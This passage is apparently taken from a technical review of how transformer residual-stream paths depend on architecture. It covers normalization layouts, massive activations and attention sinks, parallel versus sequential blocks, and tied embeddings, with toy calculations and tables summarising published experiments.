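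Training thus raised the step size well above its starting value, which the layout alone would not have done. The deeper model has more steps, but they are shorter. Under the same assumption, with the average α at every layer, the cosine between the final and initial states would be about 0.008 in the 24-layer model and 0.009 in the 36-layer one. Angular steps can therefore differ between models of different depth even when the layers together replace about the same share of the starting state.

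The step size also limits the angle. For α below one half, no proposal can turn the state by more than arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 19° for α = 0.25. The angle can therefore vary between tokens only from zero to that maximum.

Franke and colleagues developed a cheaper variant, the approximately normalized transformer or anGPT. It still normalizes each proposal, but it replaces the final normalization of the state with multiplication by a number that doesn't depend on the input. If h and s have length 1 and are at right angles, the squared length after the move is 1 − 2α + 2α², so the right factor is one over its square root. (The text prints the expression itself as the factor, which contradicts the paper's own definition and looks like a slip.)

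The state's length can now vary when the proposals are not at right angles to it. With α = 0.25 and a cosine of 0.3 between proposal and state, the length grows by about 9% at the first sublayer. Growth then slows because each move also discards a fixed fraction of the old state. If the cosine stays at 0.3, the length levels off at about 2.2.

The measured profiles agree with this. In the 500-million-parameter models that Franke and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens, the length of each layer's input rose steeply with depth in the pre-norm baseline, rose only mildly in anGPT, and stayed flat in nGPT. In a separate test, they replaced nGPT's normalization of the state with the constant factor and changed nothing else. The model's improvement over a plain GPT stayed at 3.0%, so holding the length exactly constant seems unnecessary for good performance.

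The benefit of the sphere itself is less clear. Loshchilov and colleagues reported that nGPT needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than a standard transformer. Franke and colleagues found an average speed-up of only 1.29 times over a baseline with QK-norm, and 1.8 times over one without it. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) scaled the design to a 30-billion-parameter model that mixes attention with Mamba-2 layers, a substitute for attention that takes less compute. It reached the same validation loss as an unnormalized model of the same architecture with about half the training tokens. But they also changed the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, so the gain can't be attributed to normalization alone.

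### Which measures still carry information?

The table below treats a measure as informative if it can vary with the token and isn't simply a parameter of the layer.

| Design | State length | Length of a sublayer's step | Angular step | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm, LayerNorm | yes, after subtracting the mean | yes, after subtracting the mean | yes, after subtracting the mean | yes, after subtracting the mean |
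| Pre-norm, RMSNorm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Peri-norm | yes, mainly about alignment | little | yes, below a ceiling | yes |
| Output-norm | yes, and it affects later sublayers | little | yes, below a ceiling | yes |
| nGPT | no | only repeats the angular step | yes, below a ceiling | yes |
| anGPT | yes, within a limited range | yes, mixed with changes in length | yes, below a ceiling | yes |

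The turning angle can still be used in every design, but its no-learning baseline depends on the design. In nGPT, the expected turning angle for random proposals is about 95° instead of 90°, given the average step sizes of the 24-layer model and one recorded state per block.

The ceiling on the angular step matters most for late layers. Whenever an update is shorter than the state, the sine of the angular step can't exceed the ratio of their lengths. A pre-norm sublayer can raise that ceiling for a particular token by writing a longer update, but under peri-norm the gain largely fixes the update's length. If a late update in Gemma 2 were one fifth as long as the state, the sublayer could turn the token by at most 11.5°. An observed step of 10° would be close to that maximum, whereas the same step in Llama 3 could come from a sublayer capable of writing a much longer update.

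## How do a few tokens with enormous activations distort the comparison?

Many path measurements average over tokens, which works well when the tokens have similar states. But in most trained language models, a few tokens have a handful of coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers call these values massive activations. They occur at the first token of a text and sometimes at a full stop or a line break. In Llama 3 8B, they appear in coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062 out of 4,096. The same tokens are often attention sinks, meaning that many attention heads give them a large share of their attention whatever the text is about.

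### Written early, cancelled late

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracked the largest coordinates of the state through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers write these large values, which stay almost level through the middle of the model until a few late sublayers cancel them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The table counts sublayers from the start of the model, so odd numbers are attention and even numbers are MLPs.

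| Model | Total sublayers | Written by | Cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 blocks writes the massive activations and the 31st removes them. In Llama 3 8B, they last until the final MLP. They persist because the residual stream is a sum, and the sublayers in between typically change these coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that when the residual connections are removed, massive activations still appear in early layers but mostly don't carry through to later ones.

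In Llama 2 7B, the MLP that writes a massive activation computes approximately this for each affected coordinate:

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

Here h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction of length 1, and λ is a large number set by the weights. Since h has length √d, the squared term equals d times the squared cosine between s and h. When d is 4,096, this term averages 1 for inputs in random directions and reaches 4,096 for an input that points along s. The same weights can therefore produce almost nothing for most tokens and an enormous value for one. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

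The first token meets this condition because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own normalized state, and in trained models that function turns the state toward s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary token in first position in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there. Full stops and line breaks can develop them in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

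Once the large values appear, they dominate the direction of the state. The states of different tokens with massive activations then have cosine similarities close to 1 with each other, and normalization turns them all into nearly the same vector. Attention heads can easily learn to recognize a nearly constant vector, which is how the paper explains why massive activations and attention sinks tend to fall on the same tokens.

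### One long state among twenty short ones

Suppose a text has twenty ordinary tokens with states of length 10 and a first token with a state of length 1,000, all at right angles to one another. In the next block, each ordinary token's state keeps its length but turns by 90° into a new, unrelated direction. The first token's state does not change.

| Measure | With the first token | Without it |
|---|---|---|
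| Average state length | 57 | 10 |
| Angle between the average state and the first token | 2.6° | 90° |
| Angular step of the average state | 3.6° | 90° |
| Step length of the average state | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Average of the tokens' own angular steps | 86° | 90° |

No token has a length close to 57. The average state points in almost exactly the same direction as the first token, so it appears not to change direction, even though every ordinary token has completely lost its old direction. Computing the angle for each token and then averaging the angles avoids most of this error.

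The step length of the average state is almost right because a vector that doesn't change drops out when one state is subtracted from the next. For the same reason, a first token that doesn't change doesn't affect the turning angle of the average path. Both measures are inaccurate in the blocks that write and cancel the large values. A jump of 1,000 in the first token would give the average state a step of about 48 instead of 3. It would also turn the average state by 87.5° if the first token started at length 10 and no ordinary token moved.

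The average path therefore turns sharply near the start, appears barely to move for a long stretch, and turns sharply again near the end. Adjacent-layer cosines would be low, then high, then low again. Pandey and colleagues found three similar phases in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. If a measurement pools all tokens, the first token alone could produce such phases. Their random-weight copies wouldn't reveal the problem, because massive activations develop during training. Recomputing the phases without the first token would be a simple check.

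Massive activations also distort measures of how many directions the states occupy. In the toy example, the first token holds 99.8% of the total squared length, so the 21 states measured together would appear to occupy a single direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) proposes that models mix information broadly in early layers, compute on compressed representations in the middle, and refine them selectively at the end, with massive activations controlling the compression. The states could be compressed as a collection even if each ordinary token keeps plenty of its own content.

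*OrthoRank* (2025) compared the directions of token states across layers in five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the layer where the attention sink appears, the direction of the sink token, which is the first token, barely changed, even between distant layers. Other tokens' directions changed only slightly from one layer to the next, but these changes added up, so their states in distant layers were dissimilar.

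### Changing only the normalization

To find out what causes massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one design choice or training setting at a time. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but the 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens they list come to only 10 billion. They then ran the models on web text and recorded the perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is the share of attention heads in which a single position receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

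| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Peri-norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output-norm with QK-norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Under RMSNorm, one huge coordinate shrinks all the others almost to zero. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately, so a massive activation can't be used to shrink the others.

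All three alternatives made the largest activation at least seven times smaller, while the attention sinks remained. The models also performed about equally well, so the comparison avoids the differences in model quality that confound many comparisons with post-norm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and attention sinks occur together largely because of pre-norm, and that either can occur without the other. Few patterns reported across model families have been traced this directly to a shared design choice. Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 all show this one, and all are pre-norm.

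The experiment includes no post-norm model, and the paper reports no repeats with different random seeds. Peri-norm reduces massive activations but doesn't eliminate them. With gains of 1, no coordinate of an update could exceed 64 in a model of this width, so a value of 520 requires either larger gains or at least nine updates with the same sign at that coordinate.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer from the output-norm result that massive activations serve mainly to influence queries and keys. The result has another possible explanation. In that layout, the values and the MLP take the raw state as input, so an enormous coordinate would reach them at full size. Training may suppress massive activations because they would be harmful there, whether or not they would still be useful for attention.

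Other changes had even larger effects than the normalization did. Every model in the next table is pre-norm.

| Change to the pre-norm model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| A gate on each attention head, set by the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
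| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

The last two models have the same perplexity and normalization placement, yet their largest activations differ by a factor of more than 200. The last model has the largest activations of all but few attention sinks, so the two phenomena don't always occur together in pre-norm models either. Pre-norm allows massive activations to grow very large but doesn't determine their size.

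### Why does training produce them?

Under pre-norm, lengthening a state barely changes the input to the next sublayer, so the benefit of an enormous activation isn't obvious. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for a benefit in the gradients that update the weights. When later tokens attend to the first token, its value vector receives their gradients, each weighted by the attention that token gives it. If 1,000 later tokens each give it half their attention and their gradients are equal, its value vector receives 500 times the gradient of one token. In the models they measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. On this account, training lengthens the first token's state because a longer state weakens the gradient that passes back through the normalization.

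Chen and colleagues tested the idea by weakening the gradient in another way. They multiplied each value vector v by ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C), where C is learned, which mostly affects short value vectors such as those of attention sinks. In a 300-million-parameter model, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. Its massive activations shrank, but the attention sinks stayed. A second version altered only the gradients, with similar results. It computes its outputs exactly as an ordinary pre-norm transformer does, so such a transformer can work without very large activations. The experiments cover only dense Llama-like models, and they don't rule out a role for the optimizer or the data.

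Massive activations also depend on the random seed. In their October 2026 study of how massive activations develop, McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in seed. The sink token's three largest activations were in coordinates 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the default run, the final top three coordinates were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Across the study's models, the seed also affected which token became the sink and the layer where massive activations first appeared. A difference between two architectures in where the stillness begins could therefore be due to the seed alone.

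Training length also affects how concentrated the large activations are. In Pythia-410m, the top three coordinates accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000. McClendon and colleagues trained their own small models for at most 40,000 steps, and those models still had a continuous range of large coordinates. Comparing a short controlled run with a finished public model therefore confounds differences in design with differences in training time.

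When McClendon and colleagues trained without weight decay, the largest activation did not peak during the period they observed, which agrees with the 7-billion-parameter runs. They also deleted large coordinates one at a time. The gradient changed in line with the overall length of the token's vector, as Chen and colleagues' account predicts, and the largest coordinate had no special role. These experiments show that training settings shape massive activations, but they can't show the effect of normalization placement because all the models are pre-norm.

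In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) splits the residual stream into one part for intermediate work and a protected part from which the model makes its prediction. If massive activations arose only because one stream has to do both jobs, the split should have removed them. Instead, they reappeared in whichever part the model used for its prediction. Vemula takes this as a sign that they serve a function and are not an accident of design. This reading is compatible with the normalization experiments, since massive activations may be useful to a pre-norm model and still be unnecessary in a model with another layout.

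### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

A trained model can also lose its special first token. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning. They replaced the standard deviation in the LayerNorm formula with a fixed average, one normalization at a time, and let the model recover after each change. GPT-2 Medium needed 500 steps and ended with a loss of 2.764, compared with 2.739 for a copy fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm kept.

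In the versions of GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's state vector rose from about 500 to 3,600, and attention in layer 3 caused the largest jump. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer, much like other tokens. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. As in the models trained from scratch, most of the attention sinks remained without the enormous state.

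The fine-tuning included a penalty on differences in standard deviation between token positions, which pushes directly toward this result, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it. A likely reason is that with a fixed divisor, a state seven times as long enters every sublayer seven times as large, so extra length is no longer harmless. The experiment shows that GPT-2's long first-token state depends on having normalization, but it doesn't compare one placement with another.

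### Leaving these tokens out

The usual remedy is to exclude the first token, as Heimersheim and Turner did when they measured the growth of the state in GPT-2 XL. In the toy example, this lowers the average length from 57 to 10 and shows that the average state has turned by 90°. The token has to be excluded after the model has run. If a researcher deletes it from the text instead, the second token takes its place and will almost certainly develop massive activations too.

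Excluding only the first position can miss other tokens with enormous activations. Delimiters may have them too, and in the depth-growing experiment of Ren and colleagues, the tokens that mark document boundaries accounted for most of the growth. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that looked normal until layer 22, where the MLP gave them long states pointing in almost the same direction as the first token's. A threshold on state length would catch such tokens, but it might remove many tokens from a pre-norm model and none from an output-norm one, so the two averages would cover different parts of the text.

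Some models also have coordinates that are unusually large for every token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found them even in GPT-OSS, which has neither massive activations nor attention sinks on its real tokens. Removing tokens does not remove these coordinates, so they can still keep the cosine between successive states high.

Excluding the tokens with enormous activations also hides one of the clearest effects of normalization placement. The largest activation is 3,818 under pre-norm and 520 under peri-norm, so dropping these tokens from both models will make the two layouts look more alike than they are.

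Excluding a sink token from the data doesn't remove its effect on the other tokens' paths. Attention sinks usually have short value vectors, so a head that gives half its attention to one writes a shorter update than it would if it attended only to ordinary tokens. *OrthoRank* also found that other tokens' states align more closely with the sink token's direction as depth increases, but found no such trend toward a token in the middle of the text. A researcher who excludes the sink would see short attention updates and a common drift across tokens without seeing that the sink helps explain both.

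## Do parallel attention and MLP blocks change the path or only how it is sampled?

A sequential block changes a token's state twice. Attention adds an update a, which takes the state from x to x + a. The MLP then reads x + a and adds its own update m. A parallel block, as in Pythia, adds both updates at once, so the state goes directly from x to x + a + m.

Suppose a and m both have length 1 and are at right angles. Recording the sequential block after each sublayer gives two steps with a total length of 2 and a 90° turn between them. Recording the parallel block gives one step of length 1.41 and no turn, although the token starts and ends at the same points in both cases.

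### Same updates, different records

The next table extends the example to 12 pre-norm blocks. It uses the random baseline, in which all 24 updates have the same length as the initial state and are orthogonal to it and to each other.

| | Recorded by sublayer | Recorded by block |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 24 | 12 |
| Path length | 24 | 17 |
| First angular step | 45° | 55° |
| Last angular step | 12° | 16° |
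| Turning angle | 90° | 90° |

Both columns describe the same updates. If a researcher recorded a sequential model by sublayer and a parallel one by block, the sequential model's residual state would seem to travel 41% further while rotating less at each step. The angles between successive updates match only because these updates are unrelated. If each MLP update were at 120° to the attention update in its own block, the sublayer record would alternate between turns of 120° and 90°, while the block record would stay at 90°.

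Recording points therefore have to depend on the layout. *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) defines them for several layouts to test how well a linear map can recover a sentence's grammatical structure from the states. A sequential model with L blocks usually gets 2L + 2 points, one after each sublayer and two around the embedding stage. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter pre-norm model with parallel blocks, gets L + 1. GPT-2 Small thus has 26 points for its 12 blocks and GPT-J has 29 for its 28, so the two models look about equally deep when plotted by recording point.

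Grammar was easiest to recover at point 16 in GPT-2 and at point 8 in GPT-J. In the numbering used by Vigneaux and colleagues, point 16 is just after attention in GPT-2's eighth block, and point 8 is just after GPT-J's eighth block. The two peaks are therefore almost the same number of blocks into each model, although GPT-2's is twice as late by recording point. As a share of total depth, the peak is at about 62% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J.

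The best points in BERT-base and ModernBERT, which are both sequential, also fall between attention and the MLP, where a parallel model has no state to record. But the exact position may not matter much, because when Vigneaux and colleagues normalized GPT-2's states before fitting the map, the peak moved to the end of the previous block and the score barely changed (from 0.776 to 0.774).

### Can a researcher fill in the missing state?

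A researcher can easily compute x + a for a parallel model and treat it as a state. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports measurements before attention, after attention and after the MLP in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer it calls the bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank of the states (roughly the number of directions they spread over) by 5% on average, and the MLP lowered it by 7%. The signs of these changes were the same in both models on all three datasets.

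Attention comes first in Qwen2.5, but in Pythia the analyst chooses the order, and x + m, the state after adding only the MLP update, would be just as good a middle point. The choice matters when the updates partly or fully cancel. Suppose the state is (3, 0), the attention update is (0, 4) and the MLP update is (0, −4). Adding attention first gives lengths of 3, 5 and 3, so attention seems to lengthen the state and the MLP to shorten it. Adding the MLP update first reverses their roles. The path length is 8 either way, so the order affects only some measures. Repeating the rank measurement in Pythia with the MLP update added first would show whether its signs depend on the order.

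Recording the residual stream once per block in both parallel and sequential models makes the comparison safer. This discards real intermediate states from the sequential model, but each step then covers one attention update and one MLP update in both.

### What the MLP can no longer do

The one difference that remains with matched recording is that the MLP in a parallel block can't use its own block's attention update, so information that attention brings in from other tokens first reaches an MLP one block later. Twelve sequential blocks form a chain of 24 computations, each of which can use the result of the one before, while twelve parallel blocks form a chain of only 12.

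The effect is easiest to see in the first block. Pythia's position code acts only inside attention, so its first MLP reads only the token's own embedding and writes the same update for that token in every text. In Llama 3, the first MLP reads a state that already contains information from earlier tokens.

Designers accept this restriction for speed. Besides the reduced communication between chips, *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) lists two savings: the model needs only one normalization per block, and it can merge several matrix multiplications into larger, more efficient ones.

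With random updates under pre-norm, using parallel instead of sequential blocks makes no difference to a path recorded once per block, because the updates don't depend on their input. Any difference between matched pre-norm models would therefore have to come from what the layers learn. Under post-norm, the choice does affect the path, because a sequential block normalizes twice and a parallel block only once. With perpendicular updates as long as the state, a parallel post-norm block has an angular step of 55° and a turning angle of about 102°, slightly below the 60° and 104° calculated earlier for a sequential block.

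### Rewiring trained models

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, tested how much trained sequential models depend on the MLP's response to attention. They kept the weights fixed and replaced chosen blocks with parallel versions. If A is the attention computation and Φ the MLP computation, both including their normalization, the two versions are

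sequential: x + A(x) + Φ(x + A(x))

parallel: x + A(x) + Φ(x)

The end points differ by Φ(x + A(x)) − Φ(x). To a first approximation, this is the derivative of the MLP applied to the attention update. The difference is small when the attention update is short or points in a direction that hardly changes the MLP's output.

Under pre-norm, the same attention update also rotates the MLP's input less when the residual state has a larger norm, so the most sensitive blocks may include early ones, where the norm is still small.

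Mudarisov and colleagues gave each layer a sensitivity score:

C = ‖Φ(x + A(x)) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

The denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The numerator equals the distance the replacement moves the block's end point. A score of 0.1 means that the replacement shifts the path by a tenth of the length of the parallel block's MLP update, not counting any changes this causes in later blocks.

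Mudarisov and colleagues studied GPT-2, GPT-2-large, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on web text. For the replacement test, they ranked the layers by score and replaced them least sensitive first, most sensitive first, or in random order.

| Model | Layers replaced | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 18 least sensitive | 0.02 |
| GPT-2-large | 4 most sensitive | 0.29 |
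| Mistral-7B | 8 least sensitive | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 most sensitive | 0.71 |

Half of GPT-2-large's 36 layers can thus be made parallel with almost no degradation, while making four badly chosen layers parallel in Mistral doubles the perplexity. Averaged over the layers in each set, the degradation per sensitive layer is dozens of times that per insensitive layer in GPT-2-large and more than a hundred times in Mistral. These averages come from changing whole sets of layers, so the effect of changing any single layer could be quite different. The Pythia curves were flat, as expected, because Pythia's blocks are already parallel.

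The paper's appendix defines the score differently, by whether swapping the order of attention and the MLP would change the output. The paper's own theory shows that this differs from the quantity defined in the main text. If each sublayer added 10% of its input, the order would make no difference, but a sequential block would still give 1.21x and a parallel one 1.20x. Only the main text's definition matches the replacement.

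Other measurements in the study suggest that MLP updates matter mainly because they change the state's direction. When Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the component of each MLP update perpendicular to the state, the loss rose by 0.07 to 1.72, depending on the model. Keeping only the parallel component raised it by 7.19 to 12.96, nearly as much as removing the MLPs.

They also compared the sideways part of the attention update with the state's change of direction over the block. One minus the cosine between them ranged from 0.41 in GPT-2 to 0.63 in Llama-3-8B. If the sideways parts of the attention and MLP updates were at right angles, the MLP's would be about 1.4 times as long as attention's in GPT-2 and 2.5 times as long in Llama. The two Pythia models, which use parallel blocks, fell between these two sequential models. The comparison therefore shows no sign that parallel blocks have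 a large effect, but with so few models a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

### What if the model trains that way from the start?

Replacing blocks in a trained model shows what that model relies on, but a model trained with parallel blocks can adapt to them. In *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, He and Hofmann (2023) trained 120-million-parameter pre-norm BERT-style models for 24 hours on a single consumer GPU, some with sequential blocks and some with parallel ones. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the sequential models averaged 78.9 and the parallel ones 78.5, a gap smaller than the spread across three random seeds. The parallel models trained 5% faster.

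So models seem to perform well without the MLP's immediate response to attention, even though trained sequential models can depend on it heavily. Parallel models may perform the same computation one block later, or they may divide it differently between attention and the MLP. Either change could affect the path, but He and Hofmann compared only performance and speed.

Sonkar and Baraniuk (2023) come closest to a matched comparison of states in *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers*. They made parallel versions of BERT-Large and RoBERTa-large, two 24-layer post-norm models, and measured the average cosine similarity between the tokens of a text at each layer. Without MLPs, this similarity approached 1 within a few layers, meaning all tokens pointed in nearly the same direction. With MLPs, the parallel design kept tokens apart about as well as the sequential one.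 Switching to the parallel design lowered the average score on six GLUE tasks from 92.8 to 92.2 for RoBERTa and from 89.6 to 89.5 for BERT.

They also found that attention updates in RoBERTa-large were much shorter than the states they were added to, which is one of the conditions under which parallel and sequential blocks give nearly the same result.

The comparison has a serious weakness, however. Sonkar and Baraniuk started the parallel models from the sequential models' weights and trained them for 72 hours, so some of the similarity may be inherited. They also trained the parallel RoBERTa on 20 GB of text, compared with 160 GB for the original. Similar cosines between tokens don't guarantee similar paths, because all the tokens could turn further at each layer while keeping the same angles to one another.

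No published study appears to have trained sequential and parallel language models that were otherwise alike and then measured their step lengths, angular steps and turning angles. How much the arrangement changes a trained path is therefore unknown.

### One norm or two?

Parallel blocks come in two versions. GPT-J normalizes the state once for both sublayers, while GPT-NeoX-20B, because of a coding oversight, normalizes it separately for each. Black and colleagues saw no difference in performance between the two in small-scale tests. They didn't compare paths, but there is good reason to expect little effect on those either. Both LayerNorms receive the same state, so they subtract the same mean and divide by the same standard deviation. They can differ only in their gains and offsets, which the next weights and biases in each sublayer can absorb. A model with a shared norm can therefore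 produce any path that a model with separate norms can, although training might not find the same one.

### Why not compare Pythia with GPT-2?

Pythia and GPT-2 are both pre-norm models with LayerNorm, and many researchers already have copies of both. But besides block layout, they differ in training data, tokenizer and position encoding, among other things. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's initial state and Pythia does not, so their paths differ even before the first block.

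Some of the other differences accompany the parallel design. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues set the initial scale of the MLP's output weights to 2/(L√d), where the factor of 2 accounts for the parallel arrangement. With 44 layers and 6,144 coordinates, these weights start about 14 times smaller than those in the other layers. This setting alone could cause a difference in step length early in training.

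Mudarisov and colleagues froze each model and trained a single multiplier for the MLP update in each layer. The multipliers averaged 0.85 and 0.92 in the two GPT-2 models, which are sequential, and 1.06 and 1.05 in the two Pythia models, which are parallel. These averages are poor evidence that MLPs in parallel blocks write updates that are too short, because the learned multipliers made Pythia's loss slightly worse. Mistral, which is sequential, also averaged slightly above 1, at 1.01.

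## What do tied embeddings fix about the start and end of the path?

GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in how they connect the residual stream to the vocabulary. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, using one matrix at both the start and end of the path, while Pythia learns a separate matrix for each.

Let eᵢ be the input vector of token i and uᵢ its output vector. The token's path starts at eᵢ, plus a position vector in GPT-2. After the last block, a pre-norm model normalizes the final state h and scores each possible next token j:

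scoreⱼ = Norm(h) · uⱼ

Tying sets each token's output vector uⱼ equal to its input vector eⱼ. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) reports that the two are largely orthogonal in several untied models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports average cosines of 0.012 for an untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 for Pythia-2.8B.

Even a tied model doesn't use exactly the same vectors at both ends, because the final normalization has gains and sometimes an offset. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) works out the effect for GPT-2. The gains stretch some coordinates before the comparison with eⱼ, and the offset adds a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of the text. This amount is largest for common tokens such as "the" and the comma.

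### Why a tied path isn't a loop

With tied embeddings, the path starts at the current token's vector and should usually end near a different token's vector, because the model is trained to predict the next token. A tied model with no layers would do this badly. Its score for token j after token i would be eᵢ · eⱼ, the same as for i after j, so "the" after "of" would score no higher than "of" after "the". If all the vectors had the same length, the current token would always score highest. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) analyses models of this kind and notes that tying restricts which transitions they can represent. In a full transformer, the layers have to move the state away from the current token's vector.

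Molina plotted this for the sentence "To kill two birds with one stone". In GPT-2, the path of the token "one" began near the vector for "one" and moved toward "stone". The plot covers only this sentence, and Molina warns that reducing the data to three dimensions may have changed the size and direction of the steps.

Under pre-norm, the starting vector stays in the sum unless later updates cancel it. In a tied model, whatever remains raises the score for predicting the current token again. Suppose the start and 32 updates all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, in a model with 4,096 coordinates. The final state has length 5.7, and normalization stretches it to 64, so the part along the starting vector has length 11.1. In a tied model with gains of 1, this adds 11.1 to the current token's score and multiplies its odds against an unrelated token by about 70,000. In an untied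 model where the token's input and output vectors are orthogonal, the same remainder adds nothing to that score. Training should therefore push a tied model to cancel its starting vector, while an untied model can leave it there.

### Predictions for distance and early steps

If the first and last states have lengths r₀ and r and the cosine between them is c, the squared distance from start to end is r₀² + r² − 2r₀rc. The table uses r₀ = 1.

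| Cosine between start and end | Distance if the final state has length 10 | Distance if it has length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 10.3 | 1.61 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 1.18 |

In a pre-norm model whose state grows tenfold, the distance between the first and last states depends almost entirely on the length of the last state, so tying could hardly affect it. Under post-norm, the same change in the cosine between the two states affects the distance much more. The effect of tying also depends on whether the last state is recorded before or after the final normalization.

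Tying doesn't determine the cosine between the start and end of the path either. Similar vectors for the current and next tokens would raise it, and cancelling the starting vector would lower it. In many tied models, all the token vectors share a large common component, but the path can still end far from that common direction without making the prediction worse. This is because a component shared by every output vector adds the same amount to every score, and the probabilities depend only on differences between scores.

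Tying could make the early angular steps larger if the early layers cancel the input embedding, because their updates would then point partly against the state. A sideways update of length 1 turns a state of length 1 by 45°, but by 63° if it also removes half of the state's length.

Tying can also affect the path through the length of the starting vector. Lopardo and colleagues plotted vector length against token frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. The untied input vectors had nearly uniform lengths, between about 0.8 and 1.0. The tied vectors, like the untied output vectors, lengthened with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then shortened. In GPT-2, Molina found that common words such as "for" and "in" have the shortest vectors, and odd tokens such as "SPONSORED" have the longest. Since the same update turns a short state more than a long one, the first angular steps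 in a tied model may depend on how common the token is. The position vector that GPT-2 adds would weaken this effect.

### Reading intermediate states

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the output matrix to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers did nothing. At the start of the path, this should usually return the current token if the embeddings are tied, and should return something close to noise if they are untied. So when the readout moves from the current token to the next one, tying can account for the first half of that pattern.

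Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens's top prediction in BLOOM and OPT-125M was often the input token in more than half the layers. Both models are usually described as having tied embeddings. But tying is not enough to make the states readable. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but it gave no plausible predictions before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which also has tied embeddings.

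Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to deal with such failures. For each layer it learns a translator, consisting of a square matrix A and a vector b, and computes

Norm(Ah + b) · uⱼ

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction close to the model's final prediction. A starts as the identity matrix, so the translator initially changes nothing. The remaining mismatch is measured as a KL divergence in bits, which is zero when the two predictions agree. At 7 bits, the probabilities that the lens gives to the tokens the model finally favours are too low by a factor of 128, on a geometric average.

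Belrose and colleagues note that both lenses suit mainly pre-norm models. The tuned lens uses a different simple map at each layer to extract predictions from the states, so smooth progress in those predictions doesn't imply a smooth path.

### Two versions of OLMo-1B

The Allen Institute for AI released a tied OLMo-1B in February 2024 and an untied one in July 2024. The two share a core architecture but were trained on different versions of the Dolma dataset. Lopardo and colleagues used this pair, along with the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and the untied Pythia-2.8B, to test whether a tied matrix resembles an untied model's input matrix or its output matrix. Because the coordinates of separately trained models don't line up, the researchers first fitted a rotation or a general linear map from one matrix to the other, then averaged the cosine between matching token vectors.

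| Matrices compared | OLMo-1B, rotation | OLMo-1B, linear map | GPT-Neo and Pythia, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.518 |
| Untied output and tied | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.637 |
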